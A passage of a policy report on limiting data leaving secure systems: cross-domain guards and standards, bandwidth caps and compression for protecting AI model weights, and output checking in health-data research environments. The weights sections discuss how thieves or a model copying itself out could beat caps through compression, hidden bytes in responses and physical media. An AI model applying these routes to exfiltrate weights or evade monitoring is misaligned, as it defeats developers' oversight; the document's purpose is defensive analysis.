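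In this design, people review the data that automatic checks flag, but some data moves too fast for anyone to review before it is transferred. At a 2014 exercise in Norway, ISSE carried 12 channels of video with a delay of less than half a second. A guard can check the format and markings of such a stream, but the people who choose the camera and its recipients have to decide beforehand whether the footage can be disclosed.

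ISSE also accepts only files smaller than 2 gigabytes, but an add-on cuts larger files into pieces, sends them through in parallel and reassembles them on the other side. A per-file size limit therefore doesn't limit the total amount of data that leaves, which would need a separate cap.

### Standards and laboratory tests

NIST's SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, covers these functions under AC-4, "information flow enforcement". The basic control requires a system to enforce approved rules on how information moves within it and between connected systems. Optional enhancements in the 2020 revision closely match the radar report's path.

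| Step in the pipeline | Matching AC-4 enhancement |
|---|---|
| One-way link | Enforce one-way flows with hardware (7) |
| Conversion | Parse data into a normalised internal format and regenerate it (24) |
| Format check | Use filters that fully specify the permitted structure and content (14) |
| Keyword check | Search for prohibited information and block its transfer (15) |
| Human review | Require a person's review under conditions that the organisation sets (9) |
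| Rejection | Keep failed content from reaching the other domain (31) |
| Logging | Record and audit what the filters did (26) |

A designer can use this list to check that nothing is missing, but the organisation decides many of the details, such as what counts as prohibited information. Two guards can both have a keyword filter, and one may be far better than the other.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Calculating Robustness for Boundary Controls* (2019) distinguishes a control's strength from its assurance. Strength is the control's potential to protect something, and assurance is the degree of confidence that its makers designed and built it correctly and that it works as intended. A data diode offers strong protection, and its mechanism is simple enough to examine for assurance. A filter for Word documents may be strong in principle, but assurance is harder to establish because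 an examiner has far more code and possible inputs to consider.

The Canadian method combines strength and assurance into five levels of robustness. For a connection between domains, the designer works out how much harm a failure could cause and finds the lowest security clearance held by any user on the other side. Greater harm or a lower clearance calls for a higher level. All the controls on one boundary should reach the same level, because an attacker will look for the weakest path, and even an expensive guard adds little protection if staff can still carry out unchecked discs.

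The US National Security Agency (NSA) sets tougher requirements for cross-domain solutions through its Raise the Bar programme. *Cloud burst securing data cross domains*, an article by the vendor BAE Systems, describes an NSA paper that set a deadline for all such systems in the Department of Defense to comply. Engineers sum up the programme's design rules as RAIN: security filters should be redundant, always invoked, independently implemented and non-bypassable. The radar report would therefore have to pass through at least two filters with different code, with no route around either.

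Products also undergo a laboratory-based security assessment before the NSA's cross-domain office lists them for government use. Testers can send a guard malformed files, look for ways around its filters and check that it blocks traffic when a component fails. Even good tests can cover only a small share of the files a guard might receive, and outsiders can't readily judge how demanding the tests were.

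### The criticism that guards rest on unverified code

Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues, several of whom worked for the US Air Force and had dealt with classified networks, make that secrecy part of a broader criticism in *vCDS*. They argue that buyers of current cross-domain solutions are relying on obscurity, because the specifications and evaluation results are closed to independent checking. They also cite criticism that evaluators under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, test the paperwork instead of the product.

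Daughety and colleagues' main technical objection to existing systems concerns the trusted computing base, the hardware and software on which the security of everything else depends. They argue that this base lacks formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires, and that people should not trust the systems to keep data secret without it. Their alternative uses seL4, a small operating-system kernel with formally verified properties. The kernel keeps the high-side and low-side programs apart, and a protected area of the processor shields the high side's data and computations.

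ASD's guide recommends layers of controls so that the failure of one component won't expose the high side. It also recommends varying the operating systems, platforms and software along the path, because two filters built on the same code can share the same flaw. But ASD concedes that high assurance becomes harder to establish as components grow more complex. It considers an entire cross-domain solution unlikely to go through its own High Assurance evaluation and encourages designers to include evaluated parts, such as diodes.

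The critics are right that layers of unverified code provide weaker evidence than a proof, especially against an attacker who can study the product and find several flaws. Still, a proof about the kernel covers only part of the problem. It can show that the high-side program has no unauthorised way to reach the low-side one, but not that the keyword list is complete, that a Word filter removes every hidden object, or that the radar report was correctly labelled unclassified. Even with no fault in its code, a guard on a verified kernel would release a mislabelled report.

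Verification therefore seems most useful for parts with a short, exact specification, such as the separation of programs or a checker for fixed-format messages. For free text, nobody can fully specify what the guard should block, so the guard can't be proved correct. The complaint about closed evaluations is harder to answer. A government may have good reasons to hide the details of its guards from attackers, but outsiders then have no failure rates to compare with those of human reviewers.

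### The UK's change of approach in 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre formerly organised its advice on cross-domain solutions around 13 security principles. UKAuthority reported that the centre had developed them through pilots with public and private organisations and tests by commercial laboratories. The principles covered, among other things, attacks through network protocols and content, unauthorised export, session isolation, auditing, patching and component integrity. Assessors were to measure a solution against each principle for a particular use.

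The principles gave suppliers something definite to build and sell against. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), a sales brochure, matches each principle to the company's products. *Strengthening cross-domain product assurance to support Acubed IT’s entry into international markets* (2026), from the testing company NCC Group, describes how a British cross-domain product met the centre's expectations under its Principles Based Assurance scheme. Both companies have something to sell, and neither document can establish whether a product suits a particular buyer's flow of data.

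Guidance published by the NCSC in May 2026 starts from the flow of data, describing cross-domain as "an approach to understanding and mitigating risks within your data flows". Designers should work out which data has to move, which systems it will pass through and who might attack them, and choose technology to fit. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* summarises the result as a sequence of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between zones with different levels of trust.

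The designer would trace the radar report's route from the engineer's computer to the depot's database and beyond. The depot might automatically copy every repair report to a contractor in another country. A guard at the edge of the SECRET network could then pass all its tests while the report reached people the approver had never considered. ASD had warned about such cascaded connections in its guide, but a buyer who thinks mainly about the appliance can easily overlook them.

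The guidance is for organisations that expect targeted attacks and would suffer great harm from a successful one. The NCSC assumes that attackers can develop or obtain exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws the maker hasn't yet fixed or perhaps even discovered) and can chain several attacks together. It revised the guidance partly because AI is being used to discover weaknesses, according to Digital Watch. This makes it riskier to depend on one complicated filter, since an attacker may now find its flaws faster.

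The centre also wants the methods to spread beyond defence and intelligence. *Cross domain*, a notice from the trade body techUK about an October 2026 briefing with the centre, mentions critical national infrastructure and other high-risk environments. TechRadar's opinion article *Rethinking secure file transfer for a cross-domain world* quotes the centre's warning that many systems are now connected "in ways their designers never anticipated".

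The guidance contains six new design principles. *Cyber security* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reports that the centre no longer recommends the 13 old principles for new end-to-end architectures. The centre is also retiring its older design patterns for importing and exporting data, and will replace them over time. For now the old principles remain part of its assurance scheme, so a company may have to design a new system by the new principles and have its products assessed against the old ones. Other governments will also need to update their manuals. The November 2025 edition of New Zealand's security manual (GCSB, 2025) refers readers to the old British principles.

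The new approach requires more of the organisation, because buying an approved appliance is no longer enough. Relying on the purchase alone was never safe, since ASD warns that approval of a cross-domain solution for one use does not carry over to another. These solutions are also likely to cost significantly more to run than other systems of similar scale. ASD suggests that organisations first consider sharing an existing solution, changing their work so that less data has to move, or keeping their current transfer procedures, though keeping them may carry more risk if nobody filters the content. One of these options may suit a team that exports a few reports a month better than a new pipeline.

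## The case for limiting how much data can leave

An egress limit restricts how much data can leave, so it does not depend on recognising secrets, as reviewers and guards do. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. This holds whether the thief is a hacker, an employee or the AI model itself, however cleverly they disguise the data, and even if every reviewer misses the theft and every filter has a flaw.

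Limiting how much data can leave protects model weights better than it would protect a war plan, because weights are unusually large for a secret. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes (TB) at two bytes per parameter, while a war plan fits in a few kilobytes and a researcher's notes and tables might come to a few megabytes. A thief also needs nearly all of the weights, whereas a single page of a war plan can be worth stealing. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that part of a model is worth far less than the whole.

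A limit is also easier to test than a guard, because an engineer can try to send data over the link faster than the limit allows and see whether it gets through.

### The hardware cap in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 draft as a set of additions to NIST's SP 800-53. Control SC-7(10) in that document requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration, the removal of data without permission, and to test its defences at intervals it chooses. The draft adds the hardware cap on bandwidth out of each Weight Enclave.

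An attacker who controls the enclave's computers could switch off a limit set in software, but could not speed up a link whose hardware can carry only so many bits a second. The draft also calls for monitoring, a running account of bandwidth use and searches for hidden messages, but it relies on the hardware limit if all of those fail.

The draft gives no figure for the limit. Each organisation has to work one out from the size of its model and the attackers it expects, so that stealing the weights would take unacceptably long. Thiergart and colleagues explicitly assume that protected models are much larger than the outputs that need to cross the border. If that is false, the organisation needs other controls. It could easily be false for a small, popular model. If a 20 GB model sends out 5 GB of answers a day, a thief who could use all of that traffic would have the weights in four days.

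The draft suggests several ways to keep the necessary traffic small. Systems that need a lot of data from the model can sit inside the enclave, so that this data never crosses the border. Staff can process results there and send out only a summary, such as a table of averages instead of millions of measurements. They can also strip out the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, though an evaluator may want to read it. The protected model can also send out a general plan for an experiment, which less capable models in the wider SL5 Network then carry out.

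### From a 2024 proposal to Anthropic's controls

Rinberg and colleagues cite three sources for the idea of egress limits: the 2024 RAND report that gave SL5 its name, a 2024 proposal by Ryan Greenblatt, and Anthropic's 2025 security measures. Greenblatt made his proposal in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He expected specialists to know the basic idea already, and focused on whether it could work in practice.

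He considered a company that sells access to its model and must send answers to millions of customers, which is a harder case than an isolated network. He argued that the total output of the company's best model may still be manageable. If customers wanted vastly more text from the model than it had seen in training, the company would probably do better to spend the money on training a stronger one. The model might then write roughly as many tokens (words or pieces of words) in its lifetime as it has parameters.

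Greenblatt worked through an example with GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. He supposed that its weights would take up 100 TB and that it would write a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, or 800 trillion tokens in all. If the company could compress the text to a tenth of a bit per token, it would come to about 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. His colleague Fabien Roger got below one bit per token in experiments with small models, but they thought a tenth of a bit unlikely without further measures. At one bit per token, the text would take up 100 TB, as much as the weights.

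A reader of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* on the forum LessWrong calculated how the time needed to steal a model depends on total traffic. If a thief can hide 128 bytes in each customer's session, stealing a 0.64 TB model takes more than 40 years at 10 million sessions a month, but about five months at a billion. The thief cannot use all the traffic, because customers would notice if their answers became gibberish. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking that outputs came from the expected model, which could reduce the usable share further.

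Greenblatt also sketched the equipment. The outgoing cables would be physically incapable of a high data rate, and splitters in the optical fibre would feed several independent monitors that each counted the traffic. Some monitors could come from a separate manufacturing process, in case someone had tampered with the usual hardware, and show their totals on a screen instead of reporting over a network. He put the chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out theft without a physical break-in at about 25%, and the chance that limits and compression would be a useful line of defence at about 60%. He says he is not a security expert, so these odds are an informed guess.

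Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had put "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls on the environments that hold its model weights. Its fuller report described them as more experimental than the rest of its more than 100 controls. Work on them had already forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect attacks. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult for an attacker deep inside its systems to remove the weights before being noticed. It also saw the controls as preparation for possibly having to keep weights on air-gapped networks.

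Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes network-level restrictions that make theft of multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable". The restrictions would also hinder a model that tried to copy itself out, because employees who monitor computing jobs might notice one using unusual bandwidth. The SL5 draft claims more for its hardware limit, which should make theft infeasible even if nobody notices the attempt. Anthropic's protections are also not designed to stop the most capable state attackers or insiders with access to the systems that process weights.

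A security blog's account of the next edition, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists egress limits among ten controls on the weights. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which. Its descriptions of the egress controls give no rate, so an outsider can't work out how long a theft would take.

### Setting the cap

The basic calculation is short:

time to steal the weights = size of the smallest useful copy ÷ rate at which data can leave

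A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each has 2,000 GB of weights. Under a cap of 10 GB a day, a thief would need 200 days to move them out. This assumes the thief uses the whole allowance every day, which would crowd out all legitimate traffic and probably attract attention. The assumption is still sensible because a hard cap is meant to work even when nobody is monitoring the traffic.

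The size in the formula is harder to estimate than the rate, because a thief can compress the weights before sending them. Brown and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to a sixteenth of its size, and its accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. If the trillion-parameter model shrank as much, the thief would need to move only 125 GB, which would take 12.5 days instead of 200. The researchers suspect that larger models can shrink even more, but that is an extrapolation from other measurements.

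A defender should therefore base the cap on the smallest copy that would still be worth stealing, and leave a margin for future improvements in compression. To make the theft in the example take 200 days again, the company would have to lower its cap from 10 GB a day to 625 MB. Greenblatt also raised the possibility that an intruder could use the company's own chips to train a smaller imitation of the model and steal that. He thought this would be very hard to hide, because it would occupy many chips for a long time.

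The length of a theft matters partly because a longer one gives the defender more time to notice. Brown and colleagues use a simple model in which the defender has the same chance, *p*, of detecting the theft each day. The chance that a theft lasting *T* days finishes unnoticed is (1 − *p*) to the power of *T*. If *p* is 1%, a 200-day theft succeeds about 13% of the time and a 12.5-day theft about 88% of the time. A real intruder's risk won't be the same every day, but the example shows how badly a cap can fail if its designers don't account for compression.

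A daily cap can only delay a thief who is willing to copy the weights out slowly. If the weights will be worth stealing for three years, the theft has to take longer than that, so the cap for a 125 GB copy must be less than about 114 MB a day. Alternatively, the company could set a total for the model's lifetime that is smaller than any useful copy of the weights. Once the total ran out, nothing more could leave until someone with authority approved an increase.

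The cap should also apply to all copies of a model combined, not to each cable separately. The SL5 draft allows several Weight Enclaves at different sites. If two of them hold the same model and each can send out 625 MB a day, a thief inside both could take half the weights from each and finish in 100 days, or in 50 days with access to four such enclaves.

### Compressing the text that has to leave

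Defenders can use compression too, because shrinking the legitimate text lets them set a lower cap without blocking anyone's work. Greenblatt proposed keeping a weaker model, whose loss the company could accept, on both sides of the border. The model predicts each next token of the text, and the sender transmits only the information needed to confirm or correct its predictions. A token the model considered 50% likely takes one bit, and a token it gave a one-in-a-thousand chance takes about ten. The receiver runs the same model to recover the exact text.

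Rinberg and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, measured how far text can be compressed. They report a compression ratio, the compressed size divided by the original size, counting the original as about 16.6 bits per token. On real conversations between people and chatbots, compression with a small general-purpose model gave a ratio of 0.18, and versions of the model tuned to the conversation's topic halved that to 0.09. When they instead asked a model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible and compressed the result, the ratio fell to between 0.03 and 0.04.

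To see how this affects a cap, suppose an enclave has to send out 100 million tokens of text a day and the company sets the cap at exactly that amount. The last column shows how long a thief using the entire cap would need to remove the 125 GB copy of the weights.

| Form in which the text leaves | Ratio | Cap per day | Time to remove 125 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1 | 208 MB | 20 months |
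| Exact text, general small model | 0.18 | 37 MB | 9 years |
| Exact text, small model tuned to the topic | 0.09 | 19 MB | 18 years |
| Brief rewrite | about 0.03 | 6 MB | 55 years |

The last row is only roughly comparable, because Rinberg and colleagues tested rewriting on mathematics and programming problems and not on conversations.

Their most extreme method works like the game Twenty Questions. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, attempts a problem and then writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. The questions don't have to cross the border, because the large model's side can run its own copy of Haiku to generate the same ones. Only the ten answers have to leave. They take up ten bits, between 0.06% and 0.4% of the size of a full response from Opus.

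With those ten bits, Haiku solved 23% to 72% of the problems on easier tests that it had previously failed but Opus could solve, and 7% to 38% of those on harder tests. But much of that improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. On a set of school mathematics problems, it recovered 23% with answers from Opus and 19% when it answered its own questions. On competition mathematics, it did slightly better without Opus. The researchers also gave the answering model the correct solution, which it would not have in ordinary use. The method suggests how little data might need to leave, but it is far from a substitute for the full text.

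An evaluator would gain less from all this than a company answering customers' questions. A customer may not mind a paraphrase, but an evaluator needs transcripts as evidence of exactly what the model wrote. The evaluator is therefore limited to exact compression, which on these figures makes the text at most about 11 times smaller. This method also requires the two copies of the small model to make identical predictions, and Rinberg and colleagues warn that tiny numerical differences between computers can garble everything after the first mismatch.

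Compression also conflicts with human review, because people can't read a compressed file. The old Trusted Download rules required contractors to unpack archives for that reason. A reviewer would have to read and approve the plain text first, and equipment she trusts would then have to compress that same text.

### Secrets small enough to pass

The serious objection to an egress limit is that many valuable secrets are tiny. A cap of 10 GB a day lets through about 116 KB a second, so a 60 KB description of a new training method, roughly 10,000 words, would pass in about half a second. To make it take 200 days, the company would have to lower the cap to 300 bytes a day, or about 50 words. That cap would stop evaluators from taking out even a page of notes, yet a password could still leave on the first day.

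The bandwidth limit therefore does almost nothing to prevent theft of the research and software that the SL5 draft also aims to protect, and better compression weakens it further. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a thief with access to the model could use their methods to fit more proprietary information into each bit.

A thief can also distil a model from its answers without taking its weights. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes companies that do this on an industrial scale, often through networks of fraudulent accounts. According to the blog's account of the August Risk Report, Anthropic's definition of a successful attack starts at roughly 10,000 transcripts. At 20 KB each, these would total 200 MB and take about half an hour to transfer under a cap of 10 GB a day. An evaluator's archive of transcripts could be that large, so enough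 text to train an imitation might still leave under a cap that protects the weights well.

An intruder might also leave the weights where they are and use the model inside the data centre. Greenblatt considered this less bad than theft, since the company could still discover the intruder and stop it. But the model's answers would be small enough to get past a limit on outgoing data.

A cap is still useful alongside a human reviewer, because it can leave her with one less threat to check for. Suppose an evaluator may take out 5 MB in total. The 125 GB copy of the weights is 25,000 times larger, so the reviewer can be sure the export does not contain the model, even if she can't interpret every number in it. She can spend her time checking whether the notes give away a training method.

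### Discs and drives

Limiting how much data can pass through a cable does not help if someone can walk out with a drive. Karvonen (2024) observes in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* that weights can leave a data centre through its network connection or physically. An air-gapped network has only the physical route. A 2 TB drive fits in a pocket and holds as much as the 10 GB daily cap would let through in 200 days. The compressed copy would fit on a 128 GB memory stick.

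The SL5 draft requires staff to use encrypted physical media for any transfer from a Weight Enclave that is too large for the network limit. Such transfers can be legitimate, for example when staff move a model to another enclave or share updates between two sites that are training it together. Encryption protects the data if someone loses the drive or steals it on the way, but not if the thief has the key or a dishonest employee chose what to put on the drive. Without a further rule, the cap would not apply to the largest and most dangerous transfers.

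Data carried out on physical media should therefore count against the same daily allowance as data sent over the network. If a model's allowance is 625 MB a day and an evaluator takes out 100 MB on a disc, 525 MB remains for everything else that leaves that day. A transfer between two enclaves could exceed the allowance, because the data is supposed to stay within protected systems, but it would need separate approval, an escort and a check that the drive reached the other enclave. A drive going outside those systems should not be allowed to exceed the allowance.

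It would be safer to count the capacity of the medium than the size of the files listed on it. Compromised software could write extra data to parts of a drive that a file listing doesn't show, but it can't fit 125 GB on a 700 MB disc. That much data would take 179 discs. Small media set a physical limit that holds even if the computer writing to them is compromised, much as a slow cable does for a network.

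Somebody still has to stop people from carrying out uncounted media. Greenblatt suggested a data centre with a single entrance, where guards search and scan everyone who leaves, and a rule that staff inside work in groups of five and watch one another. He conceded that a metal detector could miss a storage device containing no metal. The cap would force the thief to attempt a physical theft, which is riskier than sending files from another country, but the organisation would then depend on its guards.

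## The case for releasing only defined kinds of result, checked by trained staff

Health services, tax offices and census bureaus hold records that researchers want to study but may not take away. Many of these bodies have set up secure data environments, also called trusted research environments, safe havens or research data centres. These are isolated systems where approved researchers analyse the records and take out only results that staff have approved. *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* (Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a researcher with a table of the ages, medicines and hospital admissions of 5,000 people. She may publish that people over 60 who take a certain drug were less likely to enter hospital with heart problems, but no individual's details may leave the environment.

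This approach works well because the result, a pattern across thousands of people, looks so different from the secret, which is one person's record. The environment can therefore allow only a few kinds of summary and give its staff a specific test for each. An output checker can start on a table by checking how many people each number covers, whereas a Trusted Download reviewer had to judge whether any sentence in a technical report revealed something secret.

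Researchers also lose fairly little to these tests. Green, Ritchie and Smith (2020) point out in *Understanding output checking*, a report for the EU's statistical office, that good statistics and good privacy usually go together. An average over many people with no extreme values is more reliable than an average over three, and it reveals less about any one person. They also separate "safe" statistics from "unsafe" ones. A regression coefficient, which measures how one quantity changes with another across a dataset, is safe because its mathematical form reveals almost nothing about any individual. A table of counts is unsafe until someone has shown that the particular table is harmless.

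*Quantitative Data*, an online guide for output checkers, sorts statistics into classes that each carry the same risks and need the same checks. A pie chart, for example, belongs with tables of counts because it shows the same numbers. By July 2025 the guide had 14 classes, 12 of them fully described. The classes cover almost everything researchers normally ask to take out.

The argument is much weaker when the summary itself is secret. Averaging hides an individual patient's data, but it would not hide the average range of a classified radar or the average score of an AI model whose abilities the developer wants to keep secret. An organisation with such secrets could still define which results may leave, but it could not use the tests that protect patients.

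### The Five Safes

Most secure data environments organise their controls around the Five Safes, a framework that dates from 2003, when Britain's Office for National Statistics wanted to give researchers access to detailed records. Bailie (2025), in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, describes it as a way to divide the risk of disclosure into five parts:

- safe projects: whether this is a proper use of the data;
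- safe people: whether the researchers will follow the rules;
- safe settings: whether the system stops them from removing data without permission;
- safe data: how much identifying detail remains in the records;
- safe outputs: whether the results could reveal something about a person.

Strong controls in one part of a research environment can make up for weaker ones in another. An environment can let researchers work with very detailed records if it vets the researchers, blocks the internet and checks what leaves. Output checking therefore depends on the other controls to stop data from leaving by any other route.

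A case involving UK Biobank, which holds health data on about half a million volunteers, shows why that matters. In April 2026, de-identified records of its participants appeared for sale on overseas commercial platforms. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, says the problem lies in how data move after researchers gain access, and argues that oversight has to continue after the first approval. The biobank planned to reopen in phases, with fuller checks on researchers and their institutions and more active monitoring for violations, according to the Chinese news report *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (Caixin, 2026). Those remedies concern people and settings, because checking tables and graphs, even perfectly, can't protect records that someone takes out by another route.

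*Not fit for Purpose* (2020) objects that governments in Australia, New Zealand and the UK adopted the framework with little legal or technical analysis. The framework is a useful list of places to look for risk, but an organisation still has to decide how much risk to accept in each.

### How OpenSAFELY checks a result

OpenSAFELY, which the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute helps to run, is a platform for research on the health records of patients in England. Researchers who use it never handle the records directly. They write their analysis code using made-up data, then submit it to run on the real records. The results appear on a restricted server, where the researchers can view them but can't take them away.

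OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Outputs Policy*, last updated in October 2025, allows only aggregated data with small numbers removed. It bars any output that could identify a patient, a doctor, a single practice, or a local authority or smaller area.

Every user has to take training in disclosure control before starting, and the researcher does the first check herself. She removes small counts, rounds the others and selects only the files she needs. She then fills in a request form that explains what each file shows and what she has done to protect it. For a graph, she also has to supply the underlying numbers, because a checker can't tell from the graph how many patients each bar represents.

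Two trained checkers then examine the files independently. According to Bennett Institute's *The Opensafely Output Checking Service*, each checker gives every file one of three grades, with comments:

- approve: the file is safe to release;
- approve subject to change: this kind of output is allowed, but the researcher has to fix a problem and submit it again;
- reject: this kind of output may not leave at all, as with figures for individual practices.

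The files leave only after both checkers have approved them. This is stronger than the two-person rule for US contractors, under which the second person may only watch. Other environments divide the work differently. Under the procedure in the University of Sheffield's *Data Egress*, one team checks for disclosure, and another confirms that the right files are there and gives final approval.

OpenSAFELY's checkers are researchers who use the platform themselves. The core team is about a dozen people at the Bennett Institute, and others come from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine and the University of Bristol. They take a course developed at the University of the West of England that covers the risks of each kind of output and how to deal with a researcher unhappy about a rejection. They must then pass an assessment with sample requests and an essay-style question, whereas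 the Trusted Download procedure had no comparable exam.

The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports that the service received 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, with a median of five files per request. Checkers answered 91% of the requests within seven days and 49% within two. Of the 75 reviews they timed over three months, about 55% took less than ten minutes and about 95% took less than half an hour.

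These times run from the request to the first answer, so a researcher who has to correct a file waits longer for its release. They are also the service's own figures and are four years old, but the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) gives a similar picture, and OpenSAFELY now aims to reply within five working days. Checkers would find it hard to review unrestricted documents as quickly. A checker can review a table in minutes because she knows what a safe table looks like and the researcher has already explained the one she is checking.

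Most rejections are for fairly ordinary mistakes. OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* attributes about 30% of them to counts that researchers forgot to round, 25% to poor explanations, 20% to small counts that they should have removed, 10% to missing underlying data and 10% to unsupported file types.

The service has also narrowed what it accepts. At first it released log files, which are a program's records of its warnings and errors. Checkers struggled to separate results from long warning messages, and one log could contain many results in awkward layouts. OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* now asks researchers to read logs inside the environment and to request their release only in exceptional circumstances. It is similarly strict about web pages, which can contain embedded code that is hard to check. These limits are less convenient for researchers, but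 checkers spend less time on files they have no good way to test.

### Two safe tables that reveal one person

A table can pass every test and still become dangerous when someone compares it with another. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* works through an example about heart disease. Suppose that one table covers everyone in a study and another covers only the men. For people aged 21 to 30, they contain these numbers:

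| Aged 21–30 | With heart disease | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8 | 20 |
| Men | 7 | 19 |
| Everyone minus men | 1 | 1 |

Neither table mentions women, but anyone can subtract the second row from the first and learn that the group contains exactly one woman and that she has heart disease. A neighbour who knows she was in the study now knows her diagnosis. Statisticians call this disclosure by differencing.

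OpenSAFELY protects against it in two steps. The researcher removes every count of 7 or fewer, then rounds the remaining counts to the nearest 5:

| Aged 21–30 | With heart disease | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 | 20 |
| Men | Removed | 20 |

The subtraction no longer works, because the two populations look the same size and one of the heart disease counts is missing. The minimum count alone would not have been enough. If 12 people in the whole group and 11 of the men had heart disease, neither number would be small enough to remove, and subtracting them would still show that one woman had it. Rounding turns both numbers into 10, so a reader who subtracts them learns only that between zero and four women have heart disease.

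The threshold for removing small counts has to suit the rounding that follows. OpenSAFELY used to remove only counts of 5 or fewer, a rule that both original tables would have passed. A published 5 could then only mean 6 or 7, because the researcher would have removed 3, 4 and 5 before rounding. Under the current rule, the smallest published count is 10, which could be anything from 8 to 12.

Small slips can undo the protection. If a researcher removes one number from a column but doesn't recalculate the total, a reader can work out the missing number by subtraction. Researchers also often round the counts but calculate percentages from the exact ones. A table might show 15 patients out of 40 and give the rate as 32.5%. Only 13 out of 40 fits that percentage, so a reader can recover both exact numbers.

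Checkers therefore have to judge releases together, including releases made months apart. Kavianpour and colleagues give the example of a group that has 26 patients in one release and 27 in the next. Each number is acceptable on its own, but comparing them reveals something about the patient who joined. The same problem arises on classified networks when two unclassified files together reveal a secret.

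Green and colleagues acknowledge that, in theory, nobody can solve this problem completely, because the second table needed for the subtraction may not exist yet. Even checking against past releases soon becomes impractical. With an archive of 1,000 earlier outputs, each new output needs 1,000 comparisons. Comparing it with every pair of earlier outputs would take about 500,000 more, and with every group of three about 166 million more. Organisations therefore check a reasonable set, such as the same researcher's recent outputs.

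Rounding helps because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering which results have already been released. OpenSAFELY originally recommended it only where checkers saw a particular risk. As the number of projects grew, more of them studied overlapping groups of patients, and the service extended rounding to all counts. This puts a small error into every table, though OpenSAFELY has found that it rarely changes how a study is interpreted. Someone with many overlapping tables might still narrow down the true numbers. The service therefore sometimes asks researchers who have slightly changed a study to wait until enough patients have moved in and out of the population before running it again.

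### Fixed rules or rules of thumb

People who run secure data environments disagree about how much freedom a checker should have. In rules-based checking, the checker releases an output if and only if it passes a fixed test. In principles-based checking, the same tests are rules of thumb, and the researcher and checker can negotiate.

With fixed rules, researchers know in advance what they can take out, different checkers reach the same decision, and staff need less statistical training. A hospital that is nervous about handing over its records may also find a firm minimum count more reassuring than a promise of good judgement. Software can also apply the rules. Norway's microdata.no service makes every decision by computer and refuses any kind of output for which it has no rule. Its rules are very strict, with an initial minimum of 1,000 observations for a table, but researchers get an answer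 at once and have responded well.

Alves and Ritchie make the fullest case for negotiation in *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*. They argue that a fixed rule must both protect people and let useful results out, and that these aims conflict because a higher minimum count gives more protection but blocks more useful results. Under the principles-based approach, an environment can set a high minimum, commonly 10, and handle useful exceptions separately. A researcher may ask for an exception if the output is not disclosive, the detail matters to her work and she rarely makes such requests.

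The checker can also refuse an output that passes the test. Alves and Ritchie use two invented tables to show why. One reports that 90% of 20 men with diabetes lack a certain genetic marker. The group is large enough, but readers can work out that two of the men have the marker. In the other table, no number in the row for men with diabetes is suspicious by itself, except perhaps a count of three, but the row shows that all 20 men are overweight or obese, which discloses something about each of them.

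New rules for such cases soon become hard to apply. A ban on reporting that 0% or 100% of a group has some characteristic would catch the second table, but it would also block the harmless fact that no 16-year-olds in a study have a university degree. A researcher could also get around the ban by reporting that 37% of a group left school with no qualifications and 63% with school qualifications only, which reveals that nobody went to college.

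Negotiation also has drawbacks. Two checkers may decide differently, and a researcher can't be sure of the answer in advance. Both checkers and researchers need training. A dishonest researcher might also persuade a checker to accept something that a fixed rule would have blocked. Principles-based checking assumes that researchers are honest but sometimes careless, which is probably true of most academics but would be risky to assume of a spy or a compromised program.

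Ritchie helped develop the principles-based approach, and he and Alves concede that costs are hard to compare well. In their experience, 80% to 90% of requests are routine, 10% to 20% need some judgement about context, and 1% or 2% involve a statistic that the checkers haven't seen before. A few requests, such as those for individual records, interview quotations or video, fall outside the system, and the organisation has to decide whether the environment should handle such material at all.

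In practice, the rules-based and principles-based approaches overlap. *Quantitative Data* classes all the major British environments for social science and public health as principles-based, except Northern Ireland's. But OpenSAFELY's guide describes its rules as deliberately conservative so that fewer decisions need judgement, and it allows exceptions only rarely. HIC, the University of Dundee's Health Informatics Centre, starts with simple rules and passes harder requests to technical teams. Alves and Ritchie say that many organisations with supposedly fixed rules also make informal exceptions. They think this combines the worst of both approaches because nobody knows when an exception is possible.

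The Honest Broker Service's *Researcher Output Checking Procedures* (2026) shows how fixed rules work in Northern Ireland. Counts in a table must be at least 10, apart from counts of missing data and zeros that could not have been anything else. Staff may refuse several file types "regardless of their apparent content" because they can't check them fully. Researchers may have to wait up to 20 working days for final results. The minimum count of 10 is as high as principles-based services commonly use, so fixed rules don't have to be lax. But a researcher with an important and harmless count of 8 has no formal way to argue for its release.

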